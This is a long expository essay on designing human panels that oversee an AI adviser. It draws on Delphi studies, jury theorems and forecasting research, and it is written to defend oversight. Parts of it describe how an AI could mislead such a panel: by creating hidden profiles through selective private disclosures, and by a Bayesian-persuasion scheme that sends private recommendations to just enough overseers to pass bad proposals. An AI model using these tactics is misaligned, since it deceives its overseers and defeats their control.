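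Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose that each of five overseers has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact that all five know will come up 83 percent of the time, because any of them might mention it, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one knows. The shared facts also shape the overseers' opinions before the meeting, so they arrive leaning the wrong way.

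An AI that speaks to overseers separately could create a hidden profile without lying. Suppose it tells all five how much money the change would save. It also tells the maintenance engineer that faults fell during a trial without inspections, and tells the safety officer, who asked about dates, that the trial ran from May to September. The engineer knows that winter storms cause most of this grid's outages but doesn't know when the trial ran, and the safety officer doesn't know about the storms. Together they could see that the trial proves very little. Averaging the overseers' votes wouldn't reveal this, and a free conversation might not either if it turned to the savings, which all five have heard about.

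Hidden profiles are therefore an argument against both unstructured meetings and isolation. The round-robin in a nominal group gives some protection, because each person has to contribute items in turn before the group can settle into discussing what everyone already knows.

### Experiments with talk and with written reasons

Rowe and Wright cite two early comparisons in which nominal groups, which mix private writing and talk, made more accurate judgments than comparable Delphi groups. In one, Gustafson and colleagues (1973) asked people to estimate the probability that someone of a given height or weight was a man or a woman. The Delphi groups' second estimates, made after feedback, were no better than their first and sometimes worse.

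The other study is weaker evidence about accuracy. Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) had groups draw up a job description for dormitory counsellors, a task with no correct answer, and compared how many ideas the groups produced and how satisfied their members were. Nominal groups did well on both, but Van de Ven and Delbecq had invented the nominal-group technique. Rowe and Wright found three further studies with no notable difference between the two procedures, and one that favoured Delphi.

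*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. First, 5,180 audience members wrote down estimates of eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

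Averaging the answers of four groups gave 49 percent less error than averaging the first guesses of all 1,400 people in the groups with complete data. A second chance to think does not explain this, because on the questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced error by less than 3 percent. None of seven simple formulas, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, matched the groups' accuracy. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their agreement.

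The result does not show that a panel of five would benefit from arguing, because a single group's answer was no better than the average of five independent guesses. Navajas and colleagues found an advantage only when they combined the answers of several groups. Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but moved the groups' answers further apart, so the remaining errors were more likely to cancel. An organisation with twenty overseers might do well to split them into four groups, have each group argue separately, and then pool the four answers. The study is also limited because its questions were general knowledge and the participants had no stake in the answers.

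Panelists can exchange arguments without meeting. In a 1996 test of this, Rowe and Wright gave some panelists averages between rounds, gave others the reasons of fellow panelists without averages, and gave the rest nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but their changes tended to move them towards the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. Those who saw averages made larger changes, which did not tend to bring them closer to the truth.

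This is some of the best evidence that averaging loses something valuable, and it fits Sackman's complaint about compliance. It conflicts with RAND's finding that circulating reasons didn't help, but the students RAND tested had little more than guesses to share.

The newest evidence supports discussion less. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology after reading a debate between two AIs. In one condition, participants then discussed the question in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent after reading the debate, although the gain was not statistically significant after correction, and was 62 percent after the discussion. Voting without discussion produced the largest gains, from 43 to 62.5 percent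 for a simple majority.

Those gains are less impressive than they look, because the voting groups started lower and finished at about the same level. The participants had also read both sides before they met, so their colleagues had little to add. The power grid overseers have heard only one side, from one AI. In a separate condition closer to their situation, a single AI argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and accuracy did not improve. Nobody in that condition then discussed the question with others, so the experiment does not show whether people misled by one AI can correct each other.

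Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, and the results complicate the idea that argument favors the correct answer. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and adopted one only 8.6 percent of the time. When the seven came from different models and had different personas, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Requiring the judges to reach consensus made them less accurate. People may behave differently from AI judges with beliefs assigned by a prompt, but the difference between the panels is a reason to choose overseers with different training if they are going to argue.

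### Comparing notes on the AI

Most of this evidence is compatible with having overseers record their first judgments privately. The participants in Buenos Aires and Carro's participants wrote down their own answers before they talked, as members of a nominal group do. The dispute with those who would keep overseers apart is mainly about what should happen after the first judgments are recorded.

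On this view, the overseers should then compare what the AI told each of them. Each brings a record of their conversation. They take turns reading out a claim that affected their judgment, and the facilitator lists it with the names of those who heard it. The panel looks for claims that contradict each other and for facts that only one person received, such as the dates of the trial. It can then question the AI with everyone present, which removes some of the freedom a persuader gains from speaking to people in private.

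Members should make the comparison before they argue about the verdict, while they still have a reason to mention facts that don't support their own side. If the AI made a false claim to all five in the same words, the comparison will not expose it, and somebody has to check the maintenance log to find it.

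## The case that a shared persuader defeats separation

If all five overseers have heard the same false claim, keeping them apart will not expose it. Philosophers who study voting make a general version of this objection, which implies that a panel of isolated overseers may be little better than one overseer. Economists add that a persuader can sometimes win more votes by speaking to people separately than by addressing them all at once, which suggests that separation may even help the AI.

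### People who never meet can share a mistake

The hope that many separate judgments will beat one goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty. Even if each voter is right only 51 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 250 is right 62 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 10,000 is right 98 percent, according to Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*.

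The theorem requires unrelated errors, and a secret ballot does not ensure them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, voters usually share evidence, concepts and methods, and even the heat or noise of a room can push them the same way. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. Safeguards stop the advisers from communicating, but they all see evidence that makes the banks look healthier than they are and rely on the same assumptions about credit markets, so most of them get it wrong.

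Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, apply the point to courts. The wind might blow an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror might reasonably conclude that the person was there. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty, and you learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. You would expect the eleventh to acquit too, because ten wrong votes suggest that the evidence is misleading. If the jurors' errors were independent, the first ten votes would not help you predict the eleventh.

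In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading that evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reading. But adding jurors can't correct misleading evidence, so the majority's chance of being right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

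This limits how much anyone can learn from a verdict. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and the evidence points the right way in nine cases out of ten. By Dietrich and List's formula, a unanimous vote to convict cannot raise the probability of guilt above 90 percent, however large the jury. A court that required 95 percent could not convict anyone on the jury's vote alone.

On the power grid panel, the AI's argument takes the place of the courtroom evidence, and there is no opposing lawyer to test it. The model fits less well when overseers know things the AI did not tell them. The maintenance engineer's knowledge of winter storms, for example, is independent evidence, and the more such evidence a panel has, the less the limit applies.

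### How many judgments a panel is worth

A standard formula in statistics puts a number on the loss. Suppose *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, no judge leans high or low over the long run, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The squared error of their average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single judge. For independent judges the fraction is simply one over their number, so the panel is as good as this many independent judges:

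*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the effective number of judgments. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine, and with perfect correlation they count as one. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as 9/5, or 1.8. Adding judges soon adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5 that limit is two, and a hundred judges already count as 1.98.

AI systems used as judges have the same problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites an audit in which nine AI judges supplied about two effective votes.

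### A misleading argument in one case out of ten

The formula describes averages, and a panel that votes can do worse than the formula suggests. In the earlier panel of five, each member is wrong on one proposal in five. Without the AI, and with independent errors, the majority is wrong on 5.8 percent of proposals.

Now the AI argues for its proposals to each overseer in private. On nine proposals out of ten, the argument leaves the overseers' accuracy unchanged. On the tenth, it is misleading and raises each overseer's chance of error from 20 to 60 percent. The majority is then wrong 68 percent of the time. Over all proposals, the panel's error rate is 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 68.3, or 12.0 percent.

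Each overseer is now wrong 24 percent of the time on average. An official who knew only that figure and assumed the errors were independent would expect the panel to be wrong on 9.3 percent of proposals. This estimate becomes less accurate as the panel grows.

| Overseers | Majority wrong on ordinary proposals | Majority wrong after a misleading argument | Majority wrong overall | Overall rate if errors were independent |
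|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 68% | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 73% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| 17 | 0.3% | 80% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| 51 | under 0.01% | 93% | 9.3% | under 0.01% |

Separation still helps here, since five overseers make half as many mistakes as one. But the error rate falls only to about 8 percent, with seventeen overseers, and then rises back towards 10 as more are added, because a very large panel is almost always right about ordinary proposals but almost always wrong about misleading ones.

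The effective number does not reflect this. The errors of any two overseers have a correlation of only about 0.08, so by the formula the five are equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and an unlimited panel to nearly 13. Thirteen independent overseers with the same average error would be wrong on about 2 percent of proposals. The actual panel does much worse because its errors are concentrated on the same few proposals.

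Dietrich and Spiekermann give a starker example of a large group doing worse than a small one. Half the problems are easy, and each voter gets 99 percent of them right. The other half are hard, and each voter gets 49 percent right. One voter is right 74 percent of the time, but a huge electorate is right only half the time because it gets nearly every hard problem wrong. Similarly, in Kao and Couzin's models of animal groups, which National Geographic describes, groups of 5 to 20 chose better than an infinitely large crowd when some of the cues the animals followed were correlated.

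Dietrich and Spiekermann prove, however, that larger groups do at least as well as small ones if voters are competent more often than they are incompetent. Specifically, a voter must have a 60 percent chance of being right on at least as many problems as they have a 40 percent chance, and the same must hold for every other pair of percentages equally far from 50. Under this condition, if 80 percent of problems are easy and 20 percent are hard, a group's accuracy rises towards 80 percent as it grows. The grid example doesn't meet the condition, because the overseers have a 40 percent chance of being right on some proposals but a 60 percent chance on none.

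The value of a bigger panel therefore depends largely on whether a misleading argument makes each overseer more likely than not to err. If it raised the chance of error only to 40 percent, the panel of five would be wrong on 8.4 percent of proposals, and adding overseers would drive that rate towards zero. Advocates of separation would then be right to ask for a bigger panel. Above 50 percent, adding overseers makes the panel more likely to be wrong in the misleading cases.

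The example is also unfair to the AI because it includes only arguments that do harm. Suppose the AI's other arguments are sound and cut each overseer's error rate from 20 to 10 percent. Across all proposals, the average overseer is then wrong 15 percent of the time, down from 20 percent without the AI, but the panel is wrong 7.6 percent of the time, up from 5.8 percent. Each overseer would have good reason to welcome the AI's advice, even though it makes the organisation's decisions worse. Even if sound arguments made every overseer infallible on nine proposals out of ten, the misleading arguments on the tenth would leave the panel wrong 6.8 percent of the time overall.

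*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) describes a similar paradox in politics, where "good leaders may be bad, while bad leaders may be good." Voters who listen to a reliable opinion leader may come to hold correlated beliefs, which can make Condorcet's theorem fail.

### Following a source without sharing its errors

Estlund considers voters who defer to a nonvoting opinion leader. If the leader is right 70 percent of the time and two voters always follow, they make exactly the same errors. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) makes the same point about a crowd. If most members blindly follow one leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. Estlund nonetheless thinks that people rule out independence too quickly when voters share an influence.

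Partial deference, by contrast, can make voters more accurate without linking their errors overall. In Estlund's main example, the leader is right 80 percent of the time. Each of two voters agrees with the leader on 60 percent of questions and is right on 60 percent. Both are right on 36 percent, which is 0.6 × 0.6, as independence requires. In his comparison case, where the voters ignore the leader, they are right only 55 percent of the time.

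Voters can defer to a leader and remain independent by choosing well when to agree, which Estlund calls "adding wisdom". He derives a rule for leaders and voters who are better than chance: deference does not in itself break independence if the voter is right at least as often as they agree with the leader. An oversight panel could check this condition against its records, at least for past proposals whose outcomes are known.

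Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and an overseer agrees with it 90 percent of the time. The overseer must then be right 90 percent of the time to pass. Someone who agreed equally often but at random would be right only 82 percent of the time. If the AI is right only 70 percent of the time, an overseer who agrees with it on 90 percent of proposals cannot pass, because he or she must have accepted at least 20 mistakes in every 100 proposals and so can be right on at most 80.

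Estlund's examples show how demanding this is. In the main one, whenever the leader is wrong, the two voters are either both right or both wrong. They look independent over all questions only because they disagree unusually often when the leader is right. Estlund finds it hard to imagine what would produce such a balance in a real vote, so he offers a second example. He says the voters in it are independent whether the leader is right or wrong, but his figures fall slightly short of that. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, but both are right 23.75 percent of the time instead of the 25 percent that independence requires.

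The shortfall is to be expected, because if voters do better when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong, their errors will be correlated overall unless something makes them disagree more than chance would. Overseers could come close to this by dividing up the work, with one checking the fault log and another the weather records, so that each catches mistakes the other misses. Five people who all weigh the AI's whole case have no such protection. Estlund has shown that a shared source need not ruin a panel, but preventing the damage takes more organisation than putting the overseers in separate rooms.

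### Private messages can win more votes

So far, the AI's misleading argument could have been an honest mistake. Economists also study persuaders who want a particular decision and choose what to reveal in order to get it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model of Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each situation. The audience knows the rule and updates its beliefs correctly. Its beliefs are right on average, but the sender can still get the decision it wants more often by sending the same message in good cases and some bad ones.

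Suppose 30 of every 100 proposals are good, and an overseer approves a proposal when it has at least a 50 percent chance of being good. Without a message from the AI, the panel would reject everything. An AI that addresses all five overseers together can recommend the 30 good proposals and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Each recommended proposal then has a 50 percent chance of being good, so the panel approves all 60. A formula for public messages in *Persuasion in Networks* (2024) gives the same result: 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.3/0.7) = 0.6.

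If the AI can speak to the overseers privately, and approval takes three votes, it can do better:

1. It recommends the 30 good proposals to all five overseers.
2. It picks 50 bad proposals and recommends each to only three overseers, whom it chooses at random each time. It tells the other two to reject.
3. It tells everyone to reject the remaining 20.

Each overseer hears 60 recommendations, 30 for good proposals and 30 for bad ones (three fifths of 50). Half of the recommendations are still right, so an overseer who votes sincerely, on what he or she believes, will follow them. But the panel now approves 80 of the 100 proposals, 50 of them bad. The AI misleads each overseer no more often than it did in public, but for each bad proposal it now deceives only the overseers whose votes it needs.

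Under majority rule, larger panels make it easier for the AI to win approval, because it needs a smaller share of the votes. It wins approval for 75 proposals in 100 with three overseers, 80 with five and about 89 with fifty-one. Stricter voting rules make approval harder to win. With five overseers, the AI wins approval for 67.5 proposals in 100 if four must vote yes, and is back to 60 if all five must.

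Arieli and Babichenko worked out the best private messages for several kinds of sender, including one who needs a set number of approvals. Chan and colleagues modeled voters with different personal costs for voting yes and found that private messages still won more often than public ones. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives a seven-voter example in which private messages always win and public messages never do, because no public message persuades four voters at once.

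Comparing messages removes the AI's advantage. If the five overseers read out what the AI told them, they will see that a bad proposal received three recommendations and two rejections, and nobody will approve it. The AI then does best by telling everyone the same thing, which wins approval for 60 proposals in 100. This is a strong argument for letting overseers compare notes, although half of those 60 proposals are still bad. Occasional conversations between colleagues may not be enough. Kerman and Tenev studied voters who see only the messages of their neighbours in a network, and found that in many cases sharing messages this way did not reduce the sender's gain.

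Several of the model's assumptions fit an AI only loosely. *Persuading Voters* (2019) sets out two of them, that everyone knows beforehand how likely each situation is and that the sender commits to a message rule the voters know. Overseers seldom know what share of an AI's proposals are good, and no AI announces how often it will recommend a bad one. A trained AI does behave fairly consistently across thousands of conversations, so a developer could estimate its rule by testing it on proposals of known quality. If nobody does, overseers may trust the AI more than its record warrants and could approve more than 80 proposals in 100, or they may distrust it and approve fewer than 60.

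The sender must also want approval regardless of the merits. This fairly describes the politician or lobbyist in *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), but it may be false of a particular AI. The common-cause argument does not need this assumption, because an AI that sincerely believes a bad argument can mislead five people just as well as a scheming AI can.

The AI must also coordinate what it tells the overseers, so that exactly three of them hear a recommendation for each bad proposal it wants to pass. Suppose instead that five copies with no shared memory each recommend bad proposals at random, as often as the overseers' threshold allows. The panel then approves only about 56 proposals in 100, fewer than when the AI speaks in public. In this model, keeping the AI's conversations separate therefore matters as much as keeping the overseers separate, though the copies could still coordinate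 if each could work out what to say from the proposal and the overseer's role.

Finally, the scheme requires the overseers to vote sincerely. Under it, good proposals pass by five votes to none and bad ones by three to two. An overseer who understood this would see that her vote decides the outcome only when the other four are split two against two, which happens only with bad proposals, so she should vote to reject. Most people do not reason this way about a committee vote, but a reviewer who reads the tallies could.

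### When unanimity is a warning

A persuader who uses the same argument on everyone can lead them all to the same answer, so unanimity can be a reason for suspicion. Five independent overseers who are each right 80 percent of the time will all agree on only about 33 percent of proposals. If a panel agrees nearly every time, its members are much better judges than that, the proposals are easy, or something is influencing them all in the same direction.

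Gunn and colleagues (2016) studied the paradox of unanimity, in which overwhelming agreement can fail to convince. For the power grid panel, suppose as before that one argument in ten is misleading, but that a misleading argument now leaves each overseer 95 percent likely to be wrong. When all five overseers agree, they are wrong 21 percent of the time. When a panel of seventeen all agree, they are wrong 67 percent of the time, because seventeen overseers would rarely all reach the right answer independently but would often all be misled by the same very persuasive argument.

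With the weaker argument from the earlier example, which left each overseer 60 percent likely to be wrong, a unanimous panel of five is wrong less than 3 percent of the time, and a larger unanimous panel is wrong even less often. Unanimous panels become more likely to be wrong as they grow only if the misleading argument persuades people more reliably than their ordinary judgment leads them to the right answer.

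Sasahara and colleagues point out that someone who does not know the answer cannot tell from a single unanimous vote whether the panel is entirely right or entirely wrong. They suggest checking, over many votes, whether the panel splits less often than independent judges of the same accuracy would. They call the shortfall a "dissent deficit".

The simulations used fourteen advisers, each right 70 percent of the time. When the advisers were independent, at least two of them took each side on about 95 percent of questions. With an underlying correlation of 0.5, that happened on only 63 percent. Correlation had a much larger effect on unanimous errors. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions, while the correlated advisers were all wrong about once in 66.

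People are unlikely to allow for correlation between judgments without help. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler and colleagues in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. A manager who sees five approvals may well count them as five separate checks.

A dissent deficit is only a clue, because easy questions and overseers of unequal ability can also produce one. Correlation does not always reduce a majority's accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, whose answers have a correlation of about 0.52. The panel's majority is right 80 percent of the time, slightly more than the 78.4 percent expected if the advisers' answers were independent.

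The test can also miss a moderately persuasive AI. If an argument leaves each overseer 60 percent likely to be wrong, a panel of five will be unanimous only 9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent on ordinary proposals. The misled panels would look more divided than the others, and a reviewer who investigated only unanimous votes would miss most of the mistakes.

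## Forecasting: do structured rounds beat averages and meetings?

Forecasts are a good test of Delphi and the nominal group technique because they can later be compared with what happened. An overseer's estimate of next year's outages, for example, can be checked against the grid's records. Researchers have mostly compared the procedures with two simpler alternatives: the plain average of a statistical group, and the joint answer of an interacting group, whose members talk freely. If structured rounds are no more accurate than a plain average, an organisation could collect sealed estimates and average them without holding further rounds.

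### Counting the studies

Rowe and Wright published the best-known review of this evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) and restated it in 2001. They found that Delphi did better than statistical groups in 12 studies, worse in 2, and tied in 2. It did better than interacting groups in 5 studies and worse in 1. They reported two ties for that second comparison in 1999, but in 2001 they gave one in the abstract and summary and two in the main text, which also listed a study by Brockhoff with mixed results. Brockhoff's Delphi groups did better than face-to-face groups on almanac questions but worse on forecasts. This raises some doubt about Delphi as a forecasting method, though the forecasts may have been harder than the almanac questions.

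If Delphi were no better than its rivals and chance decided each study's winner, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 studies about 6 times in 1,000, so luck is a poor explanation of its record against averages. It would win at least 5 of 6, its record against meetings, about 11 times in 100. The record against meetings became weaker when Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions. That left three wins, one loss and two ties, and chance alone would produce a score at least that good about 31 times in 100. One of the original five wins was Van de Ven and Delbecq's dormitory study, which had no correct answers to score.

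Yet Rowe and Wright call Delphi "substantially" more accurate than traditional groups and only "somewhat" more accurate than statistical ones, the reverse of what one might expect from the counts. Both can be right, because the counts give a narrow win the same weight as a large one and a study with a handful of groups the same weight as a study with dozens.

The evidence from the 12 studies that favoured Delphi over averaging is also mixed. Only five found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi did better on most items, or by a margin that could be due to chance. In the last two, the result depended on the type of question. Parenté and colleagues' panels got better over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would. Jolson and Rossow's panels of computing staff and naval personnel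 improved on questions in their own fields and got worse on questions outside them.

Another problem is that researchers often use a Delphi panel's own first round as the statistical group, the baseline for judging its last round. This keeps the people the same, but any improvement from thinking twice counts as a benefit of Delphi. Some researchers added a control group that gave new estimates without seeing any feedback. Rowe and Wright conclude from these studies that the feedback was superfluous or even harmful. Dalkey's experiments at RAND gave conflicting results on whether people improve by rethinking alone, so we don't know how much of Delphi's lead over averages comes from the exchange between panelists.

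The six studies that compared Delphi with the nominal group technique gave mixed results, so Rowe and Wright recommend Delphi mainly because it is cheap and nobody has to travel. Training the chair of an ordinary meeting may also work. Miner found that groups whose leaders had learned to direct a discussion did better than Delphi groups, but he scored groups by multiplying the quality of a decision by how well members accepted it. An oversight panel should be wary of this measure, since a persuasive AI could raise acceptance without improving the decision.

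### Students, almanacs and missing reasons

Most of these experiments tested the cut-down Delphi described earlier, with only a mean or median as feedback. The panelists were usually students answering almanac questions, such as Rowe and Wright's example of the diameter of Jupiter. A student who has no idea of the answer may sensibly move towards the median, even though it only summarises the guesses of other students who have no idea either. An expert has grounds for an estimate and would want a reason before changing it, which a mean or median does not supply. Rowe and Wright object that these experiments judge Delphi by a weak version of it.

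They suspect that a full Delphi, in which experts share their reasons, would do better than the laboratory version. A study by Riggs offers slight support for this. Students predicted the winning margins of college football games, and Delphi improved their forecasts more for a game they knew a lot about than for one they knew little about.

But the laboratory meetings were weak as well. As Rowe and Wright concede, members of a real committee know the subject, care about the outcome, and have some idea which colleagues to discount. Engineers who have worked together for years might gain more from a meeting than students who have just met, or they might defer more to the most senior person. The experiments provide little evidence either way. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999), published in the same journal as the 1999 review, says that validation studies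 are few and often omit the relevant conditions. This makes it hard to tell which part of the procedure improves accuracy.

### Four methods on the same questions

Graefe and Armstrong avoided some of these problems by comparing four methods in one experiment. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and had 11 groups use each method. Every group estimated ten percentages. For example, students were told that 4.1 percent of Americans were 65 or over in 1900 and had to estimate the share in 2000.

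Some groups simply met and agreed on answers. In the nominal groups, members wrote down estimates alone, discussed them, and then estimated alone again. In the Delphi groups, members sat at separate computers and answered in two rounds. Between rounds, they saw everyone's estimates and any comments they had written. The remaining groups traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts whose final value depends on the true answer. The market price serves as the group's estimate.

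| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Unstructured meeting | 7.21 |

Delphi's average error was 22 percent smaller than the meetings', but the overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than the meetings on two questions and less accurate on none. The nominal groups did better than the meetings on one question and worse on another, while the markets did worse on three and better on none.

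Only Delphi significantly improved on the average of its members' opening estimates over all ten questions. This comparison may slightly overstate Delphi's gain, because Graefe and Armstrong used the mean of the opening estimates as the benchmark but took the median of the second-round estimates as the Delphi answer. A median is less sensitive to extreme estimates than a mean, so part of the gain might have come from switching from the mean to the median.

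Members had little to teach one another, since no student was likely to have special knowledge of the questions. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to have a larger advantage when members know different facts, and when a boss is in the room. That is plausible, but it remains a prediction. The thesis *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* also reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts, in which prediction markets and Delphi did equally well.

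The students' opinions of the methods did not closely match how accurate the methods were. They liked the nominal groups best on most measures. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement but had the most confidence in their group's answers, while people who had met face to face had the least confidence. An organisation that adopted the procedure its overseers preferred would probably choose one that let them talk, whether or not it made them more accurate.

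Delphi's most impressive figures come from business. In *Delphi Method*, Peter McKiernan cites a report by Basu and Schroeder on forecasts of a new product's sales over its first two years. The Delphi forecast was off by 4 to 5 percent, compared with 10 to 15 percent for quantitative methods and about 20 percent for traditional unstructured forecasts. The advantage is much larger than the laboratory studies found, but it concerns a single product, and companies have less reason to publicise a Delphi that failed.

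### Revising a private estimate after discussion

More recent work allows argument but keeps the estimates private. The IDEA protocol, which researchers at the University of Melbourne helped to develop, takes its name from the steps "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It works as follows:

1. Each participant studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
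2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers.
3. Participants discuss their reasons and evidence, and sort out differences in how they read the question. They do not try to agree.
4. Each participant privately gives a second set of answers, and the facilitator averages them.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as sea temperatures and the density of coral-eating starfish. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups that communicated by email. Of the 58 who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall.

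The groups' averages improved less. Six of the eight became more accurate and two became less accurate. On the error score Hemming's team used, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group 0.032. Among people who completed both rounds, the median group went from 0.031 to 0.027. Averaging cut the error by about a quarter, and the second round cut the groups' error by about an eighth. When a group's average changed after revision, it improved only 52 percent of the time.

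Some of the largest individual improvements came from clearing up misread questions. One participant confused the starfish count with the percentage of coral cover and predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey, then corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Overseers can easily make the same kind of mistake, for instance if one counts outage hours per customer and another counts them for the whole region. Correcting such a slip is worthwhile, but much easier than talking someone out of a mistaken argument.

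Hemming's team also looked for ways to pick good forecasters in advance. Self-rated expertise and years of experience did not predict accuracy, and people whom colleagues recommended as experts were not detectably more accurate than those recommended as novices. The average of all 58 people's forecasts was no more accurate than the average from a typical group of five to nine.

IDEA was tested earlier in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, analysed answers from 150 participants to 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Most people who changed their forecasts after discussion moved closer to what happened. Participants who commented more and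 shared more material also tended to be more accurate, though they may have been better forecasters to begin with.

The more interesting result for oversight is that discussion did not seem to make participants more likely to err together. Hanea and colleagues report that the dependence between participants' answers, after allowing for the outcomes, was effectively the same before and after they talked. This counts against the fear that any discussion ruins a panel's independence, though it does not mean that the errors were unrelated to begin with.

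Neither IDEA study had a control group that revised its answers without discussion. Both research teams acknowledge that a second look alone might explain the gains.

### Teams and people working alone

The Good Judgment Project, the university research group that won the IARPA tournament, compared ways of forecasting by randomly assigning volunteers to them (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some volunteers worked alone. Others worked alone but saw the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, much as in a Delphi round where participants don't share reasons. A third group worked in online teams of up to 25, where they could share news and criticise one another's reasoning, but each member still entered their own probabilities.

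The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. One who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. The table shows first-year scores for people who had no training in probability, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| How people worked | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
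|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, shown the crowd's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Over the whole year, team members were the most accurate, followed by people who saw the crowd's forecasts and then people working alone. In this table, team members did no better in the first week than people who saw only the crowd's forecasts, but by the last week their score was about a quarter lower (lower is better). This fits Mellers and colleagues' explanation that teams helped by sharing information, since there was more news to share as time went on. In the second year, teams were ahead of lone forecasters from the first week. According to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, teams did about 10 percent better than individuals.

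Mellers and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly disconfirm" the view that forecasters should work independently, but the scores measure individuals, so this goes too far for a panel that will average its answers. As the power grid example showed, members who move towards their group's mean become more accurate on average even if the mean does not improve. This may explain some of the benefit individuals got from the crowd's forecasts.

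*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compares pooled forecasts from the tournament, covering more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. Prediction markets were more accurate than the simple mean of people's stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for habitual over- or underconfidence. Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate than Prediction Markets* reports that this combination of teams and a statistical formula was the most accurate method. Arguing within teams evidently didn't make their forecasts unsuitable for averaging, although a plain average would not have beaten the markets.

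These teams were very different from an ordinary committee, because their members had been taught to explain forecasts and criticize constructively, and they could check any claim against the news. Team members could still all make the same mistake. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. That December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One surprise is weak evidence, but a team whose discussion has led it to a low probability scores badly when the event happens.

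The project's best results came from choosing forecasters by their track record. It took the top 2 percent of first-year forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin. They also updated their forecasts more often, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 in regular teams, so effort explains part of their success. An organisation could score its overseers' estimates in the same way if it recorded them and learned the outcomes soon enough.

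### Forecasts decades ahead

Many oversight questions will not resolve for years, and Delphi's early users faced similar questions. McKiernan recounts that RAND's researchers first applied the method to forecasts up to about 30 years ahead, on subjects such as automation, space travel and weapons. The most famous example is Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's 1964 long-range forecasting study. Japan has run national Delphi surveys of future technology since the 1970s.

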